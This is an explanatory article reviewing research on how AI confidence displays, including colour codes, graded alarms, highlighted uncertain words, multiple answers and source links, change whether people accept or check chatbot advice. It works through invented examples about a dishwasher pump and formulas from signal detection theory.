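Some people can't easily distinguish red from green, so red and green dots look similar to them. Edmonds and colleagues added the labels "low", "moderate" and "high" to their pictures for this reason. They weren't very worried about the problem, because colour blindness is uncommon, particularly among women, and 80% of patients who have bone scans are women. Chatbots have many more male users, so their designers should take the problem more seriously.

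Another solution is to give up the traffic-light colours. For *Identification of Requirements for a Postoperative Pediatric Pain Risk Communication Tool*, Wood, Correa and colleagues (2022) held focus groups at a Canadian children's hospital with ten clinicians and nine people who had experienced childhood surgery as patients or parents. The researchers used their comments to design a display in shades of blue, which are less threatening and easier for colour-blind people to tell apart. A percentage and a word such as "moderate" would appear beside the colour.

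Shades of blue lack the main advantage of traffic-light colours, because people haven't learned that dark blue means stop. The word and the number would have to convey most of the meaning. For an AI answer, a label such as "check before buying" might work even better, since it states the advice that red or amber only implies. Showing "85%" beside the dot would also restore the detail that the cut-off removed.

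Size is another possible cue. Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to choose moves in scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a soccer game. The researchers represented an AI's uncertainty by size, colour saturation or transparency. Of the three, size most affected participants' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decisions. But the researchers counted how often people changed their decisions, which doesn't show whether the new decisions were better.

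### Lessons from graded alarms

Engineers faced a similar design problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. An ordinary alarm sounds when a reading passes a single cut-off. Designers usually set this cut-off low to avoid missing a real emergency, which causes many false alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, describe two ways operators respond. Some lose trust and ignore the alarms, which is dangerous. Others check every alarm if they have the information to do so, which takes time from their other work.

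A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has several levels that show how likely it is that something is wrong. To see when that helps, imagine a chatbot that answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. At first the display has only a red mark, which appears on 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. The designer then divides the marked answers into red and amber.

| Display | Mark | Answers marked | Wrong answers among them |
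|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | red | 135 | 40 (30%) |
| Graded alarm | red | 45 | 30 (67%) |
| Graded alarm | amber | 90 | 10 (11%) |

If a check costs 10 and a mistake costs 50, an answer is worth checking when it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Users with the single alarm should therefore check all 135 marked answers, at a cost of 1,350. Users with the graded alarm should check only the 45 red ones, at a cost of 450. The ten errors marked amber cost them another 500, for a total of 950.

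If a mistake costs 200, the limit falls to 5%, and users should check both red and amber answers, so a single alarm would work just as well. An extra level is useful only when it leads to a different response, which again depends on the stakes. Amber could also call for a quicker check, such as looking at the parts diagram instead of making a phone call. But the designer would have to explain this, because the buyer can't tell from the color alone which check to make.

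Experiments suggest that people can benefit from the extra levels. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had participants do a tracking task while monitoring four changing numbers for signs of a signal. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to how likely it was that a signal was present. The researchers concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily make the work more demanding.

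In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005), the benefits were clearest when participants had a lot to do. The researchers suggest that people with a graded alarm may respond less often overall, but more often to true signals than to false alarms. They would then be better at telling the two apart, rather than just more or less cautious. But they may also ignore a low-level alert that turns out to be real, like the ten errors marked amber in the example.

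Alarms with more levels can help people make better decisions. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared a single alarm with graded alarms of three and four stages. Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages and the most with the single alarm.

It is unclear how far these results apply to lay chatbot users. Researchers in this field have often recruited students to do a simplified version of an operator's job, so most participants were probably not experts. But an operator sees the same few alarms repeatedly and can learn how seriously to take each one, while a new chatbot user has had no chance to learn this.

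Designers also have to consider the effect of unmarked answers. In alarm research, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) reports that false alarms affect both how people respond to an alert and how many precautions they take when there is no alert. If a chatbot marks only doubtful answers, users may treat every unmarked answer as green, and how much they do so could depend on whether the red marks have usually been right.

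### Colours in an AI search tool

The car-search experiment is one of the few to test how red and green affect the decisions ordinary people make with a language model. Spatharioti and colleagues first reported it in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), and the version published in 2025 gives the same main results. The researchers tested the colours as a possible solution to a problem they had already found.

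In that earlier experiment, 90 American workers on Mechanical Turk imagined running a delivery service and decided which car in each pair had more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a conventional search engine, while others used a search tool based on GPT-3.5. The second group took about half as long, and both groups did equally well on the first four pairs.

The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give its cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. People using the search engine chose the right car 93% of the time, compared with 47% for people using the language model. Nobody who received a wrong answer searched again for the same information, even though the figure was suspiciously small for such a large car. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

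For the second experiment, the researchers recruited another 120 American workers from a pool known for careful work. All of them used a search tool based on GPT-3, an even older model, because GPT-3.5 didn't provide token probabilities. The experiment worked like this:

1. Participants compared three pairs of cars and could search as often as they liked, up to a limit.
2. The tool looked up the probability of the token for each measurement in its reply. For "47.2", it used the probability of "47".
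3. One group saw measurements above 50% in green and the rest in red. Another saw only the red marks, and a third saw no colours.
4. On the first two pairs, the tool mostly gave correct measurements with high confidence. On the third, its first reply often contained a mistake, which it marked as low confidence for the two groups that saw colours.

The groups did about equally well on the first two pairs. The table shows what happened on the third.

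| Display | Chose the right car | Average searches | Rating of the tool's reliability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour | 26% | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Green and red | 58% | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Both colour displays roughly doubled accuracy because people who saw red were more likely to search again, which took extra time. The difference between 53% and 58% is only about two people if the groups were equal in size, so there is no good evidence that adding green improved decisions. The group with both colours was also slower on the first two pairs, while the group with red alone was not measurably slower. Red alone may therefore be the better choice for this kind of task. The differences in ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

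In a more detailed analysis, Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants whose first search asked for the whole comparison at once. Without colours, only 2 of 19 searched again in a meaningful way, whether the answer was right or wrong. With colours, 5 of 24 did so when the answer was right (21%) and 15 of 31 when it was wrong (48%). The numbers are small, but the colours directed the extra checks mainly to the errors, as a designer would hope, unlike the random hedges in the medical experiment.

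The conditions were unusually favourable, however, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one about the third pair. As a result, the mistakes coincided with low confidence, and anyone who searched again was likely to get the right answer. A real chatbot may mark its errors green, or repeat them when the user asks again. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in the search test described earlier came with very high stated confidence, so a traffic-light display would have shown them in green.

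The experiment is therefore best read as a test of what people do with a good signal and an easy, reliable check. Even then, more than four in ten people who saw colours chose the wrong car. In the detailed analysis, about half of those with a wrong answer did not follow it up. Participants received no bonus for accuracy and weren't spending their own money, so real buyers might take more care. Spatharioti and colleagues expect people's response to depend on the question. For example, someone who wants only a rough idea of the calories in a food might reasonably accept a number marked red.

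In pilot tests mentioned in the published version, the researchers found that displays with more than two colours were less effective. This seems to contradict the alarm research, where four stages worked better than three. One likely reason is that people who see only a few answers have little chance to learn what an extra colour means. Also, people doing the search task could only accept a number or look it up again, so there was no separate action for a third colour to indicate.

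### When green doesn't mean probable

Some AI products use red, green or orange marks that don't represent a confidence score. Google's Gemini chatbot, for example, used to have a button for double-checking a reply. According to an older Google help page, *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, the feature used Google Search to look for content related to the statements in the reply, and highlighted a statement in green if it found similar content. The highlight came with a link, though not necessarily to a page Gemini had used to write its answer.

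Orange meant that the search had found content likely to differ from the statement. According to The Day After AI's user guide *How Google's Gemini Double-Check Tool Fights AI Hallucinations*, it could also mean that the search had found nothing relevant. The DP-740 probably doesn't fit if the parts catalogue contradicts the chatbot, but the answer may still be right if nobody has written about that dishwasher online.

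Green could mislead too. If the chatbot had learned a wrong part number from an old catalogue, the search might find the same catalogue and mark the mistake green. The colour would correctly show that the answer matched what was on the web, but the buyer could easily think it meant the answer was correct. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of design examples, describes the colours as a visual expression of uncertainty, but explains that they depend on similarity to search results. The colours weren't based on probabilities, so the checking rule didn't directly apply to them.

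The feature did improve on a bare confidence score by giving users links to check. Google seems to have kept the links and dropped the colours. By October 2026, its help page, now called *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, described a Sources button and links within replies but no double-check button or coloured highlights. Not every reply has sources, but when one does, the buyer can open a source and look for the dishwasher's model number in a parts list. This takes longer than glancing at a green mark but may settle whether the pump fits.

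## Does it help to mark the doubtful words in an answer or to show several answers?

So far the buyer's 85% has applied to a single claim, that the DP-740 fits the dishwasher. A real reply would probably also mention the price, the tools and the water supply. Any of these claims could be wrong while the others are right, so a designer has to decide whether to score the whole reply, each claim or each word. The designer could instead show the buyer several replies and let the buyer see where they differ.

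### Why one score fits a long answer badly

Suppose the chatbot's reply makes five claims, with these invented chances of being correct:

| Claim | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|
| The DP-740 fits your machine | 85% |
| It costs about 200 | 60% |
| Fitting it takes half an hour | 95% |
| You need only a screwdriver | 90% |
| You should turn off the water first | 99% |

If errors in the five claims are independent, the chance that the whole reply is correct is the product of these figures, or 43%. Their average is 86%. A designer could reasonably use either number as the reply's score, and the people Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about which one a percentage means.

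Neither number shows the buyer which claims are doubtful. As *SpanUQ* (2026) notes, a single score makes people accept or reject the whole reply, while scores for its parts let them check specific claims. The buyer can then apply the checking rule to each claim separately. The price is the least certain claim, but a mistake there would cost almost nothing because the shop will show the price before the buyer pays. The fit is more certain, but a mistake would cost 200, so the expected loss is 30 and the phone call is worthwhile. A display that marked only the least certain claim would lead the buyer to check the price instead of the fit.

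### Whole answers, claims and words compared

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three levels of detail on 192 American adults. Nearly all had a degree, and none had a medical job. The researchers required some familiarity with data analysis, so participants were probably more comfortable with scores than most lay users. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

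One group of 48 saw no scores. The other three groups, of the same size, saw the same answers with one of these displays:

- a single score for the whole answer, shown as a bar that was partly red;
- a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score;
- a heat map that shaded uncertain words in red, darker for greater uncertainty, with a control for how uncertain a word had to be before it stood out.

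| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Claims | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays reliably changed accuracy. The heat map made people agree with the AI more often, but it did not make them better at telling when they should. Most designers would want red marks to reduce agreement. Because half of the answers were wrong, the overall figures imply that agreement rose from about 83% to 88% for right answers and from about 52% to 58% for wrong ones. The paper also gives separate figures for right and wrong answers, but the figures in its text do not match those in its table.

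Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the word marks gave local reassurance, which is plausible because a few red words make the rest of the text look safe. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others found them distracting and called them "visual noise". Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer had the reverse effect, reducing overreliance but also leading people to reject more correct answers. In both cases, people changed how they treated right answers as well as wrong ones.

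The claim diagram mainly reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Yet they were the least confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have treated the diagram as a form of checking in itself. Encouragingly, people in this group did more of their checking when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but this wasn't enough to make their answers more accurate.

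It is hard to know how much of this was due to the level of detail, because the scoring methods and pictures also differed. The model generated the scores for whole answers and claims as text, whereas the word scores came from token probabilities. A heat map based on better scores might have worked better, and a plain list of claims might have worked better than the diagram. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this setup as realistic because each level of detail normally comes with its own method, but designers can't conclude from it that marking words is always worse than scoring claims.

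### Why an improbable word may be right

An older experiment with programmers gives good reason to doubt the word scores. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 employees of a large American technology company. They were more expert than lay users, although half had never used an AI tool to complete code. Each participant had up to ten minutes for each of three short tasks, starting from flawed code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. For one task, the code had no marks. For another, the researchers highlighted the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability. For the third, they highlighted the tokens that programmers were likely to edit, based on corrections they had asked other programmers to make to the same code.

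| | No marks | Low-probability tokens marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked tokens that participants changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| The same tokens, changed when unmarked | – | 23% | 47% |

Participants worked faster with the likely edits marked than with the improbable tokens marked. It is less certain that marking likely edits made them faster than having no marks, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. As the last two rows show, highlighting a likely edit made programmers considerably more likely to change it, but highlighting an improbable token made almost no difference. The programmers seem to have looked at the improbable tokens, found nothing wrong and moved on. One said there were so many marks that they were noise, "so I completely ignored it".

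The marks for likely edits were close to an answer key because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A chatbot company would have to predict likely edits from records of what users changed in other answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues also warn that such records would miss errors users tend to overlook.

Improbable tokens are often correct because there is more than one good way to continue. A programmer can give a new variable almost any name, so any particular name is improbable. In an ordinary sentence such as "You can order the DP-740 from most retailers," the chatbot may have given "most" a probability of only 0.25 and divided the rest among "any", "several" and other words that would have worked equally well.

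Villavicencio and colleagues scored the uncertainty of each word as one minus the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. "Most" scores 0.75 and is shaded dark red. "DP-740", with the token probabilities from the earlier example, scores only 0.12 and is shaded pale pink. The buyer would notice a harmless word and overlook the part number, the one detail that could waste 200 if wrong. The shading would be even paler if the chatbot had learned a wrong part number thoroughly.

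Some designers still treat improbable words as warnings. For instance, the tool that Lucas and colleagues built for people who can't program presents low token probabilities as a sign that the model may be making something up. Low probabilities can be such a sign, especially for names and numbers, but the shading doesn't help readers much unless they know which words matter. Scoring claims instead of words avoids part of the problem, because software can count different wordings of a claim as the same answer.

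### What readers assume about unmarked text

Several of the programmers took the absence of a highlight to mean that the code was correct. A highlight also can't mark something that is missing, such as when the chatbot doesn't tell the buyer to turn off the water. In one programming task, deleting a single marked character was enough to pass every test, but the code still failed in a case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw that mark submitted the incomplete code, compared with two of the eleven who saw no marks. These numbers are too small to attribute the difference to the highlight.

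*SpanUQ* similarly warns that, in ordinary text, readers may reasonably infer that someone has checked the unmarked part of an answer. The risk is greatest when scores are based on repeated answers, because errors the model makes consistently go unmarked.

Highlights that mark something other than doubt can also mislead. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models highlighted the facts in a question that supported their answers. The highlights helped people who were short of time recognize correct answers, but also tended to convince them that wrong answers were correct. Someone who has used this kind of highlighting could easily misread a chatbot that highlights doubtful words.

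People like detailed marking. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), the most popular of several designs coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be factual. This has the advantage of leaving no text unmarked. Participants who had thought the answer accurate trusted it less once the colours marked its errors. But the researchers wrote both the answer and the scores by hand, so the experiment shows how people respond to correctly placed marks, which a real system can't guarantee.

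### Choosing what to check in a long answer

With a long answer, the reader may face dozens of marks and have time to follow up only a few. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to read long AI-written texts and highlight whatever seemed doubtful. Sometimes they questioned a date or a name, sometimes a whole paragraph, and sometimes the relation between two statements. One reader asked how an object observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Neither date looks wrong alone, so a score for each word or sentence might miss the conflict.

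The researchers then built U-Lens, a display that highlights doubtful words, sentences, passages and relations, and lists them in order of priority. Selecting an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. The researchers compared U-Lens with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, used both displays on different texts. Each time, they had to prepare the text for a teammate and could check only five items.

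| | Labels on every sentence | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgements about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |

With U-Lens, people wasted almost none of their checks and finished sooner, but the difference in correct judgements could be due to chance. U-Lens helped more clearly with finding doubtful claims than with the separate task of working out whether they were true. That distinction may also explain why accuracy didn't improve in the medical experiment, where some people looked for evidence and still got the answer wrong.

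Mei and colleagues changed several things at once, so the benefit could have come from the smaller targets, the ranking or the explanations. They also chose texts with a moderate number of errors. In a text with only one error, a list of a dozen doubtful points would lead to more wasted checks. U-Lens ranks items mainly by how doubtful they are, so it would put the price of the DP-740 above whether it fits.

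Six of the 18 participants worried that reading from one item marked by U-Lens to the next would fragment their understanding or make them overlook other text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others did extra checks for anything U-Lens had missed, which used up some of the time it was supposed to save.

### Showing several answers

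A designer can show users several answers to the same question instead of computing a score from them. If one answer recommends the DP-740 and another the DP-710, at least one is wrong unless both parts fit. A buyer can see this disagreement without knowing what a percentage refers to.

Researchers tested the effect of such disagreements on 252 people in the United States and Britain. They asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed each person one, two or three passages based on text from GPT-3.5. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants couldn't look anything up. The table shows how many people switched to the answer that most of their passages gave, counting only those whose first answer was different.

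| Passages | Majority answer right | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, or there was only one | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two of three agreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A single dissenting passage made people more willing to keep their own answer, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. So the disagreement made them more cautious but didn't help them judge which answer was right. Some people just counted how many passages gave each answer. One was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

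In real use, disagreement between answers could still improve decisions, because a model's answers usually vary more when it is wrong. The researchers decided which passages each person saw, so their results don't include that advantage. People who saw conflicting passages also did better on questions about the content after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three, perhaps because three were too much to read. The researchers recommend showing two answers when a system is often wrong and one when it is right more than 90% of the time, but a single question about Nobel prizes is weak evidence for that recommendation.

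Two answers are also a small sample. In the earlier example, the chatbot named the DP-740 in 70% of its replies, the DP-710 in 20% and the DP-470 in 10%. The chance that two new replies agree is

$$0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.54$$

so more than half of all buyers would see no disagreement. If the DP-740 is the wrong part, 49% of them would see two replies that both recommend it. A percentage computed from ten replies draws on more evidence, but it hides the alternatives. The chatbot could instead write, "Seven of ten replies said DP-740, two said DP-710 and one said DP-470." That keeps the reference class and gives the buyer two other numbers to look for in a parts list. It seems likely that people would find this easier to use than "70% confident", though the Nobel experiment had no group that saw a percentage, so it can't settle the question.

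No version of this display helps when the model makes the same mistake every time. In the Nobel experiment, 16 people who had first given the right answer saw two or three passages that all gave the wrong one, and 15 of them switched. All three who saw a single wrong passage also switched, so the experiment doesn't show that repetition makes an error more persuasive. But when Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, some became more confident because it gave the same answer several times. Such agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who may have learned the answer separately, because a chatbot's replies all depend on the same training.

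### Contradictions and sources in a single answer

Sometimes a reader can see that a single AI reply contradicts itself. After interviewing ChatGPT users, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

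| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a good confidence display should do. Overall accuracy was still low, partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions most people get wrong. Copying Theta every time would have given 50% accuracy.

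Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally and only in wrong answers, so Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether a contradiction would also make people reject a right answer. A display that highlighted the conflicting claims might help, and Kim and colleagues suggest trying it.

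Sources can expose an error that a model makes consistently, because they come from outside the model. But people have to open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful to begin with.

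## Do confidence displays improve decisions or only change how often people follow the AI?

Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pump fits a particular dishwasher. Without a confidence display, they accept 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones. Because the questions are yes-or-no, anyone who rejects an incorrect answer ends up with the correct one. The table shows how two invented displays might change their behaviour.

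| Display | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Final accuracy if the AI is right 70 times | Final accuracy if the AI is right 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 68% | 52% |
| A | 90% | 75% | 70.5% | 44.5% |
| B | 85% | 40% | 77.5% | 67.5% |

When the AI is right 70 times, people without a display accept 56 correct answers and reject 12 incorrect ones, so they make 68 correct decisions. Display A gains them seven decisions on the correct advice and loses them 4.5 on the incorrect advice. With the weaker AI, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, because there is much more incorrect advice to accept. If $q$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, display A helps only when

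$$0.10\,q>0.15\,(1-q)$$

which means that the AI has to be right more than 60% of the time. Display B helps with either AI because people accept more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice.

Psychologists have a measure, $d'$, that separates these two kinds of change. It comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out signals from noise:

$$d'=z(\text{share of correct advice accepted})-z(\text{share of incorrect advice accepted})$$

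Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The result is 0.59 without a display, 0.61 with display A and 1.29 with display B. People who use display A are therefore about as good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice as people with no display, but they are more willing to accept advice of either kind.

### Displays that mostly shift reliance

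A real experiment produced almost the opposite result to display A. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They had help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of the questions. One group of 20 saw only its answers, and another group of 20 also saw the probability it gave to each option.

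| | Answer only | Answer and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Final accuracy | 48.5% | 47.0% |

The probabilities made people 7.5 points more sceptical of the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, that lowers accuracy by 0.6 × 7.5 − 0.4 × 7.5 = 1.5 points, which is the difference in the last row. The same shift would have helped people if the AI had been wrong more often than right. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities had the highest accuracy, 60.5%, but it didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw only the AI's answer.

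Other studies have also found that confidence displays change how much people rely on AI overall. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) found in *More Than Confidence Scores* that people followed an AI's predictions less when they saw how uncertain it was. The effect was stronger when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than from limits in the AI's knowledge. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. In the medical experiment described earlier, marking doubtful words instead increased agreement with the AI, also without improving accuracy.

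Some displays come closer to display B. In the car-search experiment, the red marks led people to repeat mainly the searches that had gone wrong. The amount of detail may matter too. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) conclude in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* that a moderate amount of information about uncertainty best supports appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

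### When people and the AI find the same cases hard

People can respond sensibly to a confidence score and still make no better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 workers on Mechanical Turk to predict whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, including age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, they went through these steps for each of 40 more:

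1. They made their own prediction.
2. They saw information about the AI's prediction. Depending on the group, this could include the prediction itself, its confidence score, both or neither.
3. They chose whether to use their own prediction or the AI's.
4. They learned whether each prediction was right.

Participants earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one. They saw the AI's confidence score as a frequency, such as "correct 9 times out of 10" on similar people, and the researchers had checked that the score was well calibrated. On the cases the researchers chose, the AI was right 75% of the time, while participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

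Participants who saw no scores switched to the AI's prediction about equally often regardless of its confidence. Participants who saw scores switched much more often than they did when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and about as often when it was lower. Designers want this selective trust, but it did not significantly improve final accuracy. Each of the eight groups had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.

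Zhang and colleagues think confidence displays didn't improve decisions mainly because people and the AI tended to find the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, participants had usually made the same prediction already, so they had few decisions to improve. When the AI was unsure, they could use their own judgement instead, but it was no better than the AI's.

In an invented example with the same overall accuracies, the AI is confident in 50 of 100 cases and unsure in the other 50.

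| | AI confident | AI unsure | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Ana alone | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Ben alone | 55% | 75% | 65% |

Ana and Ben are each right 65% of the time on their own. Ana finds the same cases hard as the AI does, so if she has only the score to guide her, she should always follow the AI, which gives her an accuracy of 75%. The score is accurate, but it doesn't help her because her best choice is the same whether it is high or low. Ben should follow the AI when it is confident and rely on himself when it isn't, which raises his accuracy to 82.5%.

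The checking rule leads to the same conclusion. Participants had already made their own predictions, so using them took no extra effort. The lowest acceptable score is therefore $a$, the person's own chance of being right. An AI that chooses between two answers normally gives at least 50% to the one it picks, so someone who can only guess on the hard cases never has a good reason to overrule it.

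Zhang and colleagues told some participants that the AI didn't know anyone's marital status, to give them an advantage over it. This made no significant difference, perhaps because one extra fact was not enough. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022) better shows what different strengths can achieve. It combined answers statistically and found that a person paired with a less accurate AI could outperform two people, presumably because people's mistakes resemble each other more than they resemble a machine's.

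A designer could also use low confidence to decide which questions to send to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test with 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them more accurate when the AI was right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. Even on these items, people adopted incorrect AI answers more often than not.

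When the wording matched the model's confidence, readers also had no better answers of their own to use instead, so their accuracy didn't improve. A low score is probably most useful when it leads someone to a source that doesn't share the AI's weaknesses, such as the pump's manufacturer.

### AIs that are better or worse than their users

The 100-case example suggests that the same display could help people when the AI is strong and hurt them when it is weak. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) found this pattern in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*. Their 135 participants on Mechanical Turk each sorted 192 noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, knife and truck. They chose a category, saw advice from one of three image classifiers, chose again and then learned the correct answer. One classifier was worse than people on average,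 one was about as good and one was better.

About half the participants saw the classifier's first choice highlighted in green. The others saw all 16 categories, with darker green for those the classifier was more confident in. The table shows the effect of displaying confidence this way.

| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
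| About as good | no significant change | 41% higher |
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These are changes in odds, so the effects on accuracy were smaller than they may look. If 80% of answers would have been right without the display, raising the odds by 14% would increase that to 82%. If 70% would have been right without it, lowering the odds by 23% would reduce that to 64%.

With the best classifier, people changed their answers less often but were right more often. Lower reliance alone can't easily explain this, since following a better AI less often would normally reduce accuracy. The display probably helped people choose when to follow the AI. With the worst classifier, people changed their answers more often and were right less often, much like people using display A with the weaker AI.

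Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the harm. The least accurate classifier also had the least well calibrated scores, which may have misled people. The experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor accuracy. The confidence display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which some people may have adopted, so the score was not the only difference between the groups.

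### Why a less accurate AI can be more helpful

How much an AI helps depends on its confidence scores as well as its accuracy. Suppose one AI is right in 55 of 100 cases and its scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A person who is right 55% of the time alone can accept the 55 right answers and solve the other 45 cases unaided, getting about 25 of them right, for a total of about 80. If another AI is right in 66 cases but its scores don't indicate which ones, the same person can do no better than follow it every time and get 66 right.

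Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this an inversion. They call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", where metacognition means knowing how much one knows. An inversion requires a person who can contribute. In this example, the less accurate AI is the better partner only if the person can solve at least 11 of the remaining 45 cases (about 24%).

Li and Steyvers also derive a formula for scores that separate right and wrong answers less perfectly. Let $a$ be the person's accuracy alone and $q$ the AI's accuracy. Let $d$ be the distance between the AI's typical confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in standard deviations after converting the scores to log odds. An ideal user follows the AI whenever its score implies a better chance of being right than $a$. The expected accuracy is then

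$$a\,\bigl[q\,\Phi(r)+(1-q)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr]+q\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr]$$

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(q)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal curve below $x$ and $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The first part of the sum covers cases where the score is too low and the person answers alone. The second covers right answers that the person accepts from the AI. The distance $d$ is related to the more familiar AUC by $\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$.

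The researchers tested the idea on 110 adults in the United States, assigning each person to one of five AIs. Each participant watched 100 three-second animations of dots in four colours. After each animation, they chose the most common colour, rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and could then revise their own answer and rating. They then learned the correct answer. Here are the results next to the accuracy that the formula gives for an ideal user who, like the average participant, is right 55% of the time without the AI.

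| AI accuracy | AUC of its scores | Ideal user's accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

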